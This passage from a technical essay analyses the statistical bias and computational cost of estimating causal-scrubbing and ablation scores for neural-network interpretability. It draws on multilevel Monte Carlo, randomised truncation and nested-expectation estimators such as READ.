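$$|m_\ell| \le (bK)^\ell s_\ell \qquad\text{and}\qquad |\text{bias}| \le \sum_{\ell=d+1}^{L}(bK)^\ell s_\ell$$

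If $bK$ is below 1 and no $s_\ell$ exceeds $s$, the sum is at most $s\,(bK)^{d+1}/(1-bK)$. With four parents per node, $K = 0.1$ and $s = 1$, this bound is 0.107 at a truncation depth of 2 and 0.017 at a depth of 4. But with $K = 0.3$, $bK$ is 1.2 and the terms of the bound grow with depth.

We derived this bound for causal scrubbing and expect it to have little practical use for large transformers. A node with 100 parents needs $K$ below 0.01, and worst-case constants are usually much larger than the typical effect of a swap. The bound also fails if $f$ is accuracy, because an arbitrarily small change in the network's output can turn a right answer into a wrong one. It does show that the bias stays small when nodes have few parents, each parent has a weak effect, and members of the same equivalence class have similar activations.

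The omitted corrections can raise or lower the loss. Each extra level destroys more information, which can raise the loss and make a truncated score too favourable to the hypothesis. Consistent with this, Redwood Research's scores for the parenthesis checker fell as the hypotheses became more specific. But Redwood also warned that independent draws can average out harmful variation, which would lower the loss.

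In a small example of our own, a node adds the outputs of two important parents, each of which is half the correct answer plus an error with mean 0 and variance 1. The loss is the squared error of the sum. If the recursion stops at this node, both parents run on the same input. If it goes one level deeper, they run on separate inputs with the same correct answer, so their errors are independent and the expected loss is 2.

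The expected loss before that step depends on how the two parents' errors were related. If the errors are always the same, the truncated loss is 4 and the correction is −2. If they always cancel, the truncated loss is 0 and the correction is +2. A hypothesis can contain both arrangements at different depths, so the corrections can change sign from one level to the next. A truncated loss is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the full loss.

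### Multilevel Monte Carlo

A researcher need not choose between fast, biased runs and slow, unbiased ones. Giles (2008), in *Multilevel Monte Carlo Path Simulation*, dealt with the same choice in simulating randomly changing quantities such as share prices. Large time steps make the simulation fast but biased, and smaller steps improve accuracy but take more computation. Giles did most of the sampling with large steps and separately estimated the effect of using smaller ones. Stefan Heinrich had earlier used a similar idea to compute families of integrals.

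For causal scrubbing, truncation depth can take the place of step size. This application is ours. The method starts from the identity

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_L] = \mathbb{E}[Y_0] + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\mathbb{E}[Y_\ell - Y_{\ell-1}]$$

and estimates each term on the right from its own independent set of samples. The total is unbiased for the full hypothesis however few samples the deepest terms receive.

The saving comes from coupling. To sample $Y_\ell - Y_{\ell-1}$, the program makes two runs that share every draw down to depth $\ell-1$. Only the deeper run goes on to make the draws for depth $\ell$. In the pseudocode below, `k` is the number of levels that the deeper run has left:

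```
pair(node, ref, k):
    if node is an input: return ref, ref
    other = random input from the dataset
    for each parent p of node in the network:
        if p matches an interpretation node q that feeds node:
            new = random input on which q has the same value as on ref
            if k == 1: deep[p] = activation of p on new
            else:      shallow[p], deep[p] = pair(q, new, k - 1)
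        else:
            shallow[p] = deep[p] = activation of p on other
    if k == 1: shallow_result = activation of node on ref
    else:      shallow_result = node's function applied to shallow
    return shallow_result, node's function applied to deep
```

Calling `pair(output, x, ℓ)` on a random input gives one value of $Y_{\ell-1}$ and one of $Y_\ell$. If swaps at depth $\ell$ have little effect, the two values are nearly equal, so their difference has a small variance. Drawing the two values separately would lose this advantage, just as it would in a paired comparison.

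Let $v_\ell$ be the variance of one sampled correction and $C_\ell$ its cost, with $v_0$ and $C_0$ referring to $Y_0$ itself. With $N_\ell$ samples at depth $\ell$, the estimate has variance $\sum v_\ell/N_\ell$ and costs $\sum N_\ell C_\ell$. Giles (2013), in *Multilevel Monte Carlo methods*, finds the best allocation with a Lagrange multiplier. The number of samples at each depth should be proportional to $\sqrt{v_\ell/C_\ell}$, and for a target variance $V$ the results are

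$$N_\ell = \frac{1}{V}\sqrt{\frac{v_\ell}{C_\ell}}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\sqrt{v_k C_k}, \qquad \text{total cost} = \frac{1}{V}\Big(\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\sqrt{v_\ell C_\ell}\Big)^2$$

### A worked example

Suppose the full depth is 4 and every important node has four important parents, so a run to depth $d$ takes $4^d$ units. A single run has a variance of 1 at any depth, so sampling full runs directly takes 256/V units. Suppose $v_0$ to $v_4$ are 1, 0.2, 0.025, 0.003125 and 0.00039, so after depth 1 each correction has an eighth of the variance of the one before.

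If a correction at depth $\ell$ takes $4^\ell$ units of computation, the square roots in the formula are 1, 0.894, 0.632, 0.447 and 0.316. They add up to 3.29, so the multilevel estimate takes about 10.8/V units, or 4% of the computation needed for direct sampling.

This slightly understates the cost, because each correction needs the shallower run as well. A coupled pair costs up to $4^\ell + 4^{\ell-1}$, a quarter more than the deeper run alone, which raises the total to about 12.7/V. For a standard error of 0.01, the best allocation is then:

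| Depth | Variance of correction | Cost per sample | Samples | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 35,607 | 35,607 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 7,122 | 35,610 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 20 | 1,259 | 25,180 |
| 3 | 0.003125 | 80 | 223 | 17,840 |
| 4 | 0.00039 | 320 | 40 | 12,800 |

The total is about 127,000 units, whereas direct sampling would take 10,000 full runs, or 2.56 million units. The total drops further if the researcher already knows the intact network's exact average loss on the dataset. That average is the depth-0 term, so only the corrections are left to estimate, which takes about 6.6/V units.

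These savings depend on the correction variances shrinking quickly. If all four stay at 0.2, the compute required is about 208/V when a pair takes as much compute as one run, and 256/V when the pair's extra compute is included. The multilevel estimate then takes at least as much compute as direct sampling, and it is more work to program.

If both runs have a variance of 1, a correction variance of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of 0.9 between them, so it doesn't indicate poor coupling either. Below a correlation of 0.5, the difference between the two runs has a higher variance than the deeper run alone. *A weighted multilevel Monte Carlo method* (2024) bounds the required computation in terms of $\sqrt{1-\rho_\ell^2}$, where $\rho_\ell$ is the correlation between adjacent levels. Multiplying the shallower run by a coefficient before subtracting it, as with a control variate, can give this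 kind of reduction. At a correlation of 0.9, the variance falls only from 0.2 to 0.19, but at 0.3 it falls from 1.4 to 0.91.

### The complexity theorem

Giles's main theorem describes how the cost grows as the permitted error shrinks. It assumes an unlimited sequence of levels and three rates, with $Y$ standing for the quantity that the levels approach:

- the bias $|\mathbb{E}[Y_\ell - Y]|$ is at most a constant times $2^{-\alpha\ell}$;
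- the variance of one correction is at most a constant times $2^{-\beta\ell}$;
- the cost of one correction is at most a constant times $2^{\gamma\ell}$.

If $\alpha$ is at least half the smaller of $\beta$ and $\gamma$, a multilevel estimator can achieve a mean squared error below $\varepsilon^2$ at a cost proportional to

$$\begin{cases}\varepsilon^{-2} & \text{if } \beta > \gamma\\[2pt] \varepsilon^{-2}(\log\varepsilon)^2 & \text{if } \beta = \gamma\\[2pt] \varepsilon^{-2-(\gamma-\beta)/\alpha} & \text{if } \beta < \gamma\end{cases}$$

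When variance falls faster with depth than computation per sample rises, most of the computation is at the shallow levels, and the total grows as it would for an ordinary average. When the two rates are equal, the computation is spread evenly over the levels. When computation per sample rises faster, most of the total is at the deepest levels. The worked example has $\beta = 3$ and $\gamma = 2$, so it falls under the first, favourable case. If the correction variances were constant, $\beta$ would be 0 and the deepest level would account for about half of the computation.

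*When are Unbiased Monte Carlo Estimators More Preferable than Biased Ones?* (2024) gives the computation required to sample at a single truncation depth as $\varepsilon^{-(2+\gamma/\alpha)}$. With $\gamma = 2$ and $\alpha = 1.5$, halving the error multiplies the required computation by about 10, compared with 4 for the multilevel estimator.

The theorem applies only partly to causal scrubbing. A recursion through a network ends at the input, so the deepest level has no bias, and the finite cost formula is a better guide than the limiting rates. The more serious difference is that Giles could rely on existing theorems about how fast time-stepping errors shrink, but nobody has proved a comparable result for the depth of a scrubbing hypothesis.

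The Lipschitz bound gives one sufficient condition for the favourable case. Giles observes that the variance of a difference can't exceed its mean square, and bounds the mean square using the Lipschitz constant. The same argument, with $s_\ell$ now a root-mean-square distance, gives $v_\ell \le (bK)^{2\ell}s_\ell^2$. If all $b$ parents are important, the computational cost rises by a factor of about $b$ per level, so the favourable case holds when $b^3K^2 < 1$ and the $s_\ell$ don't grow. With four parents, $b^3K^2 < 1$ means $K < 1/8$. Actual variances may fall faster than the bound, because the effects of independent swaps partly cancel.

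*Multilevel Monte Carlo methods* (Giles, 2015), a survey, describes running many simulations at low accuracy and relatively few at high accuracy. Multilevel sampling reduces the number of high-accuracy runs but not the computation each one requires, so even a few full-depth runs are infeasible for a hypothesis with 10¹³ paths.

### Choosing the depth at random

A multilevel estimate that stops short of depth $L$ still has truncation bias. Randomising the depth removes it. For each sample, the program picks a depth $N$, with probability $p_\ell$ of picking depth $\ell$, runs one coupled pair at that depth and divides the difference by the probability of having picked it:

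$$Z = \frac{Y_N - Y_{N-1}}{p_N}, \qquad Y_{-1} = 0$$

The correction at depth $\ell$ turns up with probability $p_\ell$ and weight $1/p_\ell$, so on average it counts exactly once, and the expectation of $Z$ is the full telescoping sum. Syed and Wang (2023), in *Optimal randomized multilevel Monte Carlo for repeatedly nested expectations*, use this form recursively in their READ estimator for averages that pass through non-linear functions. In a variant that Chang-Han Rhee and Peter Glynn analysed, the program keeps every correction up to the random depth:

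$$Z' = \sum_{\ell=0}^{N}\frac{Y_\ell - Y_{\ell-1}}{P(N \ge \ell)}$$

*Strongly Efficient Rare-Event Simulation for Regularly Varying Lévy Processes with Infinite Activities* (2023) states the theorem behind this variant. $Z'$ is unbiased with finite variance if the mean squared error of $Y_{\ell-1}$, divided by the probability of reaching depth $\ell$, has a finite sum over all depths. Deep levels must therefore be reached often enough to keep this sum finite, but rarely enough to keep the average cost finite. Both are possible when $\beta > \gamma$, and *When are Unbiased Monte Carlo Estimators More Preferable than Biased Ones?* recommends probabilities proportional to $2^{-(\beta+\gamma)\ell/2}$. *Unbiased estimators and multilevel Monte Carlo* (2015) points out that ordinary multilevel sampling achieves its best rate under the same conditions.

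With a finite network, the variance and the average amount of computation are finite if every depth has some chance of selection, but a single experiment can still give a misleading estimate. In the worked example, the best probabilities for $Z$ give depth 4 about a 1 in 1,100 chance of selection per sample, so its correction is multiplied by about 1,100. An experiment with 1,000 samples has a 41% chance of never selecting depth 4. If that happens, the estimate contains no information about the deepest part of the hypothesis, and its standard error does not reflect the omission. The estimator is unbiased only because other repetitions of the experiment would include a depth-4 correction with a very large weight.

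If a full-depth run is impossible, the researcher has to cap the random depth, which brings back some truncation bias. *When are Unbiased Monte Carlo Estimators More Preferable than Biased Ones?* includes a capped version that keeps the bias below half the target error, but choosing the cap requires knowing how quickly the bias shrinks. *Optimal Unbiased Estimation for Expected Cumulative Cost* (2018) compares random with fixed truncation under a fixed budget, counting both bias and variance. This is also the right way to compare them in causal scrubbing.

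### A pilot test for truncation

Researchers should measure what truncation leaves out before using a truncated score to evaluate the full hypothesis. We suggest the following test, adapted from checks in multilevel software.

The first step is to decide how much bias is acceptable. In the lecture slides *Stochastic Simulation*, which are based on Giles's, Reisinger assigns a quarter or a half of the permitted mean squared error to the squared bias. If the permitted root-mean-square error in the loss is 0.05, a quarter share allows a bias of up to 0.025. In the earlier example, where the intact and shuffled losses differ by 2.0, that bias equals 1.25 percentage points of loss recovered.

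If full runs are feasible at all, the next step is to couple them with truncated runs. The program makes both runs with the same draws down to depth $d$ and records $Y_L - Y_d$. The mean of this difference is the negative of the bias, so estimating the bias requires no assumption about rates. In the worked example with a truncation depth of 2, the difference has a standard deviation of at most 0.076, so the mean over 100 pairs has a standard error of at most 0.0076.

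Truncation passes if the whole confidence interval for the bias lies within the limit. A statistically insignificant difference isn't enough, because a small pilot can miss a large bias. Suppose the 100 pairs have a mean difference of 0.012 with a standard error of 0.0076. The 95% interval, from −0.003 to 0.027, includes zero but extends beyond the limit of 0.025, so the researcher needs more pairs. Alternatively, the researcher can add the mean difference to a truncated estimate from separate runs. The resulting two-level estimate is unbiased for the full hypothesis, and its variance is the sum of the two variances.

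The pilot should also include pairs at each intermediate depth, to estimate the means, variances and compute per sample needed for a multilevel estimate. Reisinger describes a check on the code. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are separate estimates of $\mathbb{E}[Y_{\ell-1}]$, $\mathbb{E}[Y_\ell]$ and $\mathbb{E}[Y_\ell - Y_{\ell-1}]$, then $a - b + c$ should be close to zero. If its magnitude is more than three times the sum of the three standard errors, the code almost certainly has a bug, such as a coupled run that draws from the wrong equivalence class.

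The number of pairs matters most where differences are rare but large. Reisinger suggests that ten samples may be enough for a rough estimate of a variance, but warns that outliers can greatly raise the number needed. Accuracy is an extreme case, because each difference is −1, 0 or 1. If the two runs disagree on 1% of pairs, a pilot with 100 pairs has a 37% chance of finding no disagreement and estimating the variance as zero. Even finding no disagreement in 300 pairs is compatible with a rate of about 1%. The optimal allocation does not prevent this problem. For a standard error of 0.05, it would assign only two pairs to depth 4 in the worked example, too few to check whether the variance there is 0.00039.

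When full runs take too much compute, the only option is to extrapolate the remaining bias. If each mean correction is smaller than the last by a constant factor $r$, the corrections beyond depth $d$ add up to at most $|m_d|/(r-1)$. Suppose the mean corrections at depths 1, 2 and 3 are 0.30, 0.10 and 0.04, and take $r = 2.5$. Extrapolating from depth 3 gives a remaining bias of 0.04/1.5, or about 0.027. Extrapolating from depth 1 gives 0.032. Reisinger's slides use the largest of three such extrapolations, which guards against a correction that is near zero only because the sign is changing. The estimate should also allow for sampling error. If the 0.04 has a standard error of 0.01, using a value two standard errors higher, 0.06, gives a remaining bias of 0.04. All three estimates exceed 0.025, so truncation at depth 3 fails if that is the largest bias allowed.

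Even a pass would be weak evidence. Giles calls bias estimation the weak point of his algorithm and sees no easy remedy. The problem is worse for causal scrubbing because each depth of a hypothesis tests different claims about different parts of a network, whereas successive levels of Giles's method solve the same equation with smaller steps. If a hypothesis is right about the last three layers and wrong about the first, its corrections would be close to zero at every depth the pilot can reach and large at a depth it can't. Without any full-depth runs, a researcher should report the truncated score as a result about $h_d$ and state which claims in the full hypothesis remain untested.

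## When averages pass through non-linear functions

A full-depth run gives an unbiased score only because the program averages the losses at the end and leaves that average alone. Many interpretability scores instead apply a non-linear function to an average over random replacements. Such a score is a nested expectation:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\,g\big(\mathbb{E}[Z\mid x]\big)\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $Z$ is a quantity that depends on the random replacements, and $g$ is non-linear. If the program can only estimate the inner average from $M$ samples, it passes the estimate's error through $g$ as well, and the error no longer averages out. (In this section $M$ is always a number of inner samples, not the intact network's loss.)

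Mean ablation involves a nested expectation whenever the mean is an estimate. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) evaluates circuits by mean-ablating everything outside them, and the rest of the network is a non-linear function of the inserted means. A score also becomes a nested expectation if the researcher averages scrubbed predictions before computing a loss, or counts the inputs on which an ablation's average effect exceeds a threshold.

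### Average loss and the loss of the average

Suppose a scrubbed network assigns the correct answer a probability of 0.1 half the time and 0.9 the other half, depending on the replacements. The loss is $-\ln p$, which is 2.303 or 0.105, so the average loss is 1.204. The average prediction is 0.5, and its loss is 0.693. The average loss and the loss of the average prediction are different estimands, so more sampling will not remove the difference.

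Causal scrubbing estimates the average loss. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, do the same for ablated models, taking the expectation over the ablation's randomness outside the loss. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) instead takes the expectation inside the loss in SAGE, a method for measuring how much each input feature contributes to a model's performance. SAGE hides some features, averages the model's predictions over the values those features could take given the visible ones, and then computes the loss of that average. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) still defines SAGE this way. The 2020 paper contrasts SAGE with conditional permutation tests, which take the expectation outside the loss. By our reading, causal scrubbing is closer to those tests.

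A good argument for averaging predictions first is that, if the model is an ideal classifier, its average prediction over the hidden features is the best possible prediction from the visible ones. With log loss, the improvement over guessing from label frequencies then equals the mutual information between the visible features and the label. The average loss has no such interpretation, because it also penalises the model for being confident in individual draws. In the example, the average prediction has the same loss as a 50/50 guess, but the average loss is much higher because half the runs are confidently wrong.

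On the other hand, no single run of the scrubbed network outputs the averaged prediction, so that prediction may score well even when every individual run does badly. If the hypothesis is about how well the network performs with its activations resampled, the right quantity to estimate is the average loss over runs.

The same choice arises with divergences, which measure how far apart two distributions are. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures a circuit's faithfulness as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the full model's output probabilities to the circuit's. With resampled activations, a researcher can compute one divergence per draw and average them, or average the circuit's probabilities over the draws and compute one divergence. Only the second is a nested expectation, and it gives a lower value unless the circuit's probability for each answer with nonzero probability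 under the full model is the same in every draw.

### The leading bias

Let $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ be the mean and variance of $Z$ for a given input, and $\hat\mu$ the average of $M$ independent samples. If $g$ is smooth, a Taylor expansion around $\mu$ gives

$$g(\hat\mu) \approx g(\mu) + g'(\mu)(\hat\mu-\mu) + \tfrac12 g''(\mu)(\hat\mu-\mu)^2$$

The middle term has an expectation of zero. The expectation of $(\hat\mu-\mu)^2$ is $\sigma^2/M$, so

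$$\mathbb{E}[g(\hat\mu)] - g(\mu) \approx \frac{g''(\mu)\,\sigma^2}{2M}$$

This is the plug-in bias, so called because the program plugs an estimate into $g$ in place of the true average. For the prediction above, $\mu = 0.5$, $\sigma^2 = 0.16$ and $g''(\mu) = 1/\mu^2 = 4$. Ten inner samples give a bias of 4 × 0.16/20 = 0.032 and an expected result of about 0.725. We also calculated the exact expectation by summing over all possible sets of draws:

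| Inner samples | Leading-bias formula | Exact expectation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.013 | 1.204 |
| 2 | 0.853 | 0.949 |
| 10 | 0.725 | 0.729 |
| 100 | 0.696 | 0.696 |
| No limit | 0.693 | 0.693 |

With one inner sample, the program computes the average loss. As $M$ grows, the result moves towards the loss of the average. Two researchers who use different values of $M$ can therefore get different scores for the same hypothesis on the same network, even with unlimited reference inputs.

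Rainforth and colleagues use Jensen's inequality to show that the bias is always upward for a strictly convex $g$ and downward for a strictly concave one. Log loss is convex in the predicted probability, so too few inner samples make a hypothesis look worse than it is. For a KL divergence, we applied the formula above to each possible answer $y$ and obtained a leading bias of $\sum_y p(y)\,\mathrm{Var}(q(y))/(2M\bar q(y)^2)$, where $p$ is the full model's distribution, $q$ the scrubbed one and $\bar q$ its average. The bias is large when answers that are likely under the full model have low and variable probabilities under the scrubbed one.

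For some functions the bias is easy to avoid. With squared error, the formula is exact and the bias is $\sigma^2/M$. It can be avoided because, as Rainforth and colleagues point out, the square of an expectation equals the expected product of two independent samples. In the earlier example of a node that squares an input of 0 or 2, the square of the average is 1. Multiplying two independent draws gives 4 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, which also averages to 1. The same method works for any whole-number power, but the logarithm would need an infinite series of powers.

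The published guarantees for SAGE make this bias easy to miss. One theorem shows that the estimates converge to the right values if the numbers of outer and inner samples both go to infinity. Another shows that their variance is inversely proportional to the number of outer samples, whatever the number of inner ones. If the number of inner samples is fixed, a confidence interval based on that variance will shrink around the wrong value as outer samples are added. Each SAGE estimate is a difference between two losses, but their biases cancel only partly because the predictions vary more when more features are hidden.

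### One mean shared by every input

In mean ablation, every input usually receives the same estimated mean, so the errors are no longer independent across inputs. Let $h(m)$ be the network's average loss over inputs when the ablated activation is set to $m$. If $\hat\mu$ is the mean of $M$ activations, testing the network on more and more inputs brings the score closer to $h(\hat\mu)$. The remaining error is

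$$h(\hat\mu)-h(\mu) \approx h'(\mu)(\hat\mu-\mu) + \tfrac12 h''(\mu)(\hat\mu-\mu)^2$$

The first term averages to zero over repetitions of the whole experiment, but it is fixed within one experiment, with a typical size of $|h'(\mu)|\sigma/\sqrt{M}$. If $h'$, $h''$ and $\sigma$ all equal 1 and the researcher estimates the mean from 100 activations, the typical error is about 0.1 and the bias is 0.005. If losses also have a standard deviation of 1 across inputs, a test on a million inputs has an apparent standard error of 0.001, a hundredth of the typical error.

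When the activation is a vector, as it usually is, the bias is $\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)/(2M)$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $h$, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the ablated activations, and the trace sums the diagonal entries of their product. Ablating many components at once adds terms to this sum, so a sample that is large enough for ablating one attention head may be too small for ablating everything outside a circuit.

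Estimating a new mean for every input would average out the first-order errors but waste samples. In the example, using 100 activations for each of a million inputs would still leave the bias of 0.005. A single mean computed from the same 100 million activations would have a typical error of 0.0001 and almost no bias. In practice, one pass over the dataset gives its exact mean, which removes the problem.

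*Sample Complexity of Sample Average Approximation for Conditional Stochastic Optimization* (Hu, Chen and He, 2019) also separately analyzes problems where the inner variable is independent of the outer one. Mean ablation is one of these problems because the inserted mean doesn't depend on the input under test. This is no longer true if the mean is conditional, such as an average over inputs in the same equivalence class.

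### Thresholds on individual inputs

A researcher may want to know the share of inputs on which an ablation has a large effect. This is the probability that an input's average effect exceeds a threshold $c$, so $g$ is a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at $c$.

*Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) deals with this in models that use heart ultrasound to estimate how much blood each beat pumps out. It classifies cases by whether ablating the ventricle, the chamber being measured, has a large effect on the model's output. The replacement pixels are random, so each measured effect is partly noise, and some cases cross the threshold by chance.

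For our own example, suppose true effects are normally distributed across inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, and individual measurements of the same input have a normal error with variance 3. About 2.3% of true effects exceed 2. If the researcher averages three measurements per input, the averages have a variance of 2, and 7.9% of them exceed 2. So at most three in ten of the inputs whose averages exceed 2 have a true effect that large. With 30 measurements per input, the share of averages above 2 falls to 2.8%, but measuring more inputs doesn't reduce the excess.

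To find out how noisy its measurements are, the ultrasound paper makes two independent batches, $A$ and $B$, of three draws per case and computes

$$\lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)}{\mathrm{Var}\big((A+B)/2\big)}$$

In this formula, $A$ and $B$ are the batch means. Their errors are independent, so their covariance estimates the variance of the true effects. $\lambda$ is the share of the variance in the pooled measurements that comes from the true effects, which would be 0.67 in our example. The paper also sets its threshold at a fixed quantile of the measured effects. This keeps the number of selected cases constant, though noise can still cause the wrong cases to be selected.

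Rainforth and colleagues also found that the bias fluctuates as $M$ changes in a simulation of cancer treatment, where doctors treat a patient if the estimated chance of success exceeds a threshold. This happens because each simulated outcome is a success or a failure, so the estimate can take only certain values. The same would happen if we applied a threshold to a scrubbed network's accuracy. With three runs per input, the average accuracy on each input is 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 select the same inputs.

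Financial risk managers face the equivalent problem when they estimate the probability of a large loss. *Nested Multilevel Monte Carlo with Preintegration for Efficient Risk Estimation* (2026) combines multilevel sampling with preintegration, which smooths the step by integrating over one variable before sampling the rest.

### How fast the error shrinks

With $N$ outer samples and $M$ inner samples for each, the total is $T = NM$. Rainforth and colleagues prove that the mean squared error is of order $1/N + 1/M$ if $g$ is Lipschitz in the inner average and both the inner samples and the values of $g$ at the true inner averages have finite variance. If $g$ is also continuously differentiable with a bounded second derivative, the order improves to $1/N + 1/M^2$. The $1/M^2$ term comes from squaring the plug-in bias derived above.

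For a given $T$, $N$ should be proportional to $M$ in the Lipschitz case, which gives an error of order $T^{-1/2}$. In the smooth case, $N$ should be proportional to $M^2$, which gives $T^{-2/3}$. The best split can differ for realistic budgets. In one test, the best number of outer samples was about $T^{0.5}$ for a thousand samples in total and about $T^{0.6}$ for ten million, compared with $T^{0.67}$ in theory. When $M$ was held constant, the estimates converged to a wrong answer.

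A score can also have several levels of nesting. Consider a variant of causal scrubbing that replaces each important activation with its average over the equivalence class. If the program does this at every level of the recursion, each node receives estimated averages of values that other nodes computed from estimated averages. For $D$ levels of nesting, the best rate for smooth functions is the $T^{-2/(D+2)}$ given earlier, and the Lipschitz condition alone gives only $T^{-1/(D+1)}$. Halving the root-mean-square error then requires the following increases in the number of samples:

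| Levels of nesting | Lipschitz functions | Smooth functions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary average) | 4 times | 4 times |
| 1 | 16 times | 8 times |
| 2 | 64 times | 16 times |
| 3 | 256 times | 32 times |

Neural networks do not always meet these conditions. The ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is Lipschitz but has a corner, so it falls in the slower column. Log loss is not even Lipschitz, because its slope grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. If every prediction is at least 0.1, as in the example, the slope is at most 10 and the second derivative at most 100. A bound based on these maximums allows a bias of 0.8 with ten inner samples, but the actual bias is 0.036. For functions that aren't Lipschitz, Rainforth and colleagues prove a weaker form of convergence that requires only the average error in $g$ to vanish as $M$ grows, but they give no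 rate for it.

The slow rates disappear if the outer variable takes only a few values. A program can estimate one inner average for each value, and for Lipschitz functions the mean squared error is then inversely proportional to the number of samples, as it is for an ordinary average. We think this case is common in causal scrubbing. In the three-number example, the distribution of scrubbed predictions depends on the reference input only through node D's answer. A researcher who wants the loss of the average prediction can therefore pool all runs with the same answer and estimate two averages, one for yes and one for no. With 1,000 runs split evenly, each average comes from 500 predictions rather than the few that a single reference input would get.

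### READ

Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues (2016), in *On the Pitfalls of Nested Monte Carlo*, prove that no general-purpose nested method can be unbiased for every integrable $g$, provided that the inner estimator's errors don't shift different functions in opposite directions. They add in a footnote that randomised truncation could work for particular functions. Syed and Wang's READ estimator uses randomised truncation, with the number of inner samples playing the same role as the truncation depth in the previous section.

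For a single level of nesting, one call of READ goes as follows:

1. Draw an outer value $x$.
2. Draw a whole number $n \ge 0$ from a geometric distribution, so that $n$ has probability $p_n = r(1-r)^n$.
3. Draw $2^n$ inner samples for that $x$.
4. Apply $g$ to the average of all the samples. Then apply $g$ separately to the average of the odd-numbered samples and the average of the even-numbered ones, and take the mean of those two results.
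5. Subtract the result for the halves from the result for the full set, and divide by $p_n$. If $n = 0$ there are no halves, so return $g$ of the single sample divided by $p_0$.

Each half contains $2^{n-1}$ samples, so its result has the same expectation as a plug-in estimate from that many samples. The difference in step 5 therefore estimates how the plug-in result changes when the number of inner samples doubles. As with a random truncation depth, dividing by $p_n$ makes these changes add up, on average, to the limit with infinitely many samples, which has no plug-in bias.

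With $r = 0.6$ and the prediction that is 0.1 or 0.9, a call with $n = 0$ returns either 2.303/0.6 = 3.84 or 0.105/0.6 = 0.18. A call with $n = 1$ returns (0.693 − 1.204)/0.24 = −2.13 if it draws one of each value, and 0 if it draws the same value twice. One of these results is negative, which a loss can't be, and none is close to 0.693, but the average over many calls is close to 0.693.

The choice of $r$ balances computation against variance. The average number of samples is $\sum_n 2^n p_n$, which is finite only if $r$ is greater than 1/2. For smooth functions, the errors of the two halves cancel to first order, so the difference in step 5 shrinks roughly in proportion to $2^{-n}$. The sum over $n$ of its square divided by $p_n$ is finite only if $r$ is less than 3/4. Any $r$ between these limits gives an unbiased estimator with finite variance and an average of $r/(2r-1)$ inner samples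 per call.

With more levels, step 3 produces each of the $2^n$ inner values by running the whole procedure one level down. These values are unbiased estimates of the next inner average, which is all the method requires. The recursion stops at the innermost level, where the procedure draws a single sample.

Syed and Wang prove that READ is unbiased and has finite variance if the function at each level has a bounded second derivative with respect to the inner average and the innermost quantity has a finite moment of order $2^{D+1}$. For three levels of nesting this is the sixteenth moment, which is finite for any bounded or normally distributed quantity. For any fixed $D$, averaging independent calls then gives a root-mean-square error of $\varepsilon$ with an expected number of samples of order $\varepsilon^{-2}$, as for an ordinary average, so halving the error takes four times as many samples.

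The constant in front of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ does depend on depth, and according to the READ paper, the computation needed for a single call grows at least exponentially with $D$. The permitted range of $r$ narrows at each deeper level, with upper limits of 0.75 at the outermost level, 0.603 at the next and 0.547 at the third. We calculate from these limits that one call needs on average more than 1.5 innermost samples for one level of nesting, 4.4 for two, 25 for three and 290 for four. READ can therefore remove the bias from a few nested averages but is impractical for a recursion through dozens of layers.

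ReLU networks and the maximum function don't satisfy the smoothness condition. For functions that are only Lipschitz, READ remains unbiased and its expected computation is finite, but its variance may be infinite. Syed and Wang show that the mean absolute error can still reach $\varepsilon$ with computation of order $\varepsilon^{-2(1+\delta)}$, for any $\delta$ between 0 and 1/2. However, a standard error computed from the calls would be unreliable.

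### Methods from 2025 and 2026

*Multistage Conditional Compositional Optimization* (Şen, Hu and Kuhn, 2026) addresses the infinite variance by capping the number of inner samples. Its estimator uses the same odd and even halves but limits $n$ to a maximum, which leaves a small bias. For Lipschitz functions the cost is of order $\varepsilon^{-2}\log(1/\varepsilon)^{2D}$. Şen, Hu and Kuhn say this is the first finite guarantee for general non-smooth functions at any depth in which the power of $1/\varepsilon$ doesn't grow with $D$. For smooth functions the cost is of order $\varepsilon^{-2}$, as with READ.

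Suppose $n$ is capped at 10 and $r = 1/2$, the value they recommend for non-smooth functions. The bias is then of the same order as that of a plug-in estimate with 1,024 samples at each level, but the average number of samples is only about 5.5. With three levels, each call uses about 170 innermost samples on average, compared with over a billion for the plug-in estimate. However, the variance is higher. Their bound on it grows at each level by a factor of about 22 times a constant, so the program needs many calls. The total computation still usually grows exponentially with depth, which they think is unavoidable.

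Their method also allows the inner averages to be vectors, whereas READ as published takes a single number at each level. Activations are vectors, so the recursive averaging variant of causal scrubbing would need the newer method or an extension of READ. Şen and colleagues also give explicit bounds on the plug-in bias at any depth. For smooth functions, the bound adds up one term like $g''\sigma^2/(2M)$ for each level, each multiplied by the Lipschitz constants of the functions further out, so an error deep in the recursion matters less if the later steps dampen it.

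Other recent work concentrates on one level of nesting. *Nested Expectations with Kernel Quadrature* (2025) replaces the plain averages with weighted ones and also develops a multilevel version. The weights exploit the smoothness of the function being averaged, and it isn't clear what smoothness would mean for text inputs. *Optimized Multi-Level Monte Carlo Parametrization and Antithetic Sampling for Nested Simulations* (2025) tunes multilevel estimators for financial risk, and *Quantum speedup of non-linear Monte Carlo problems* (2025) develops faster algorithms for quantum computers. Plain nested Monte Carlo is still the most widely used method, according to *MiniMMD* (2026), a thesis that includes the kernel work.

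### Ratios of averages

An unbiased score can become biased in the last step of the analysis if the researcher divides it by another estimate, takes its absolute value or picks the best of several scores. These operations are also non-linear, but they act on the final average, so the bias they introduce usually shrinks as the number of runs $N$ grows.

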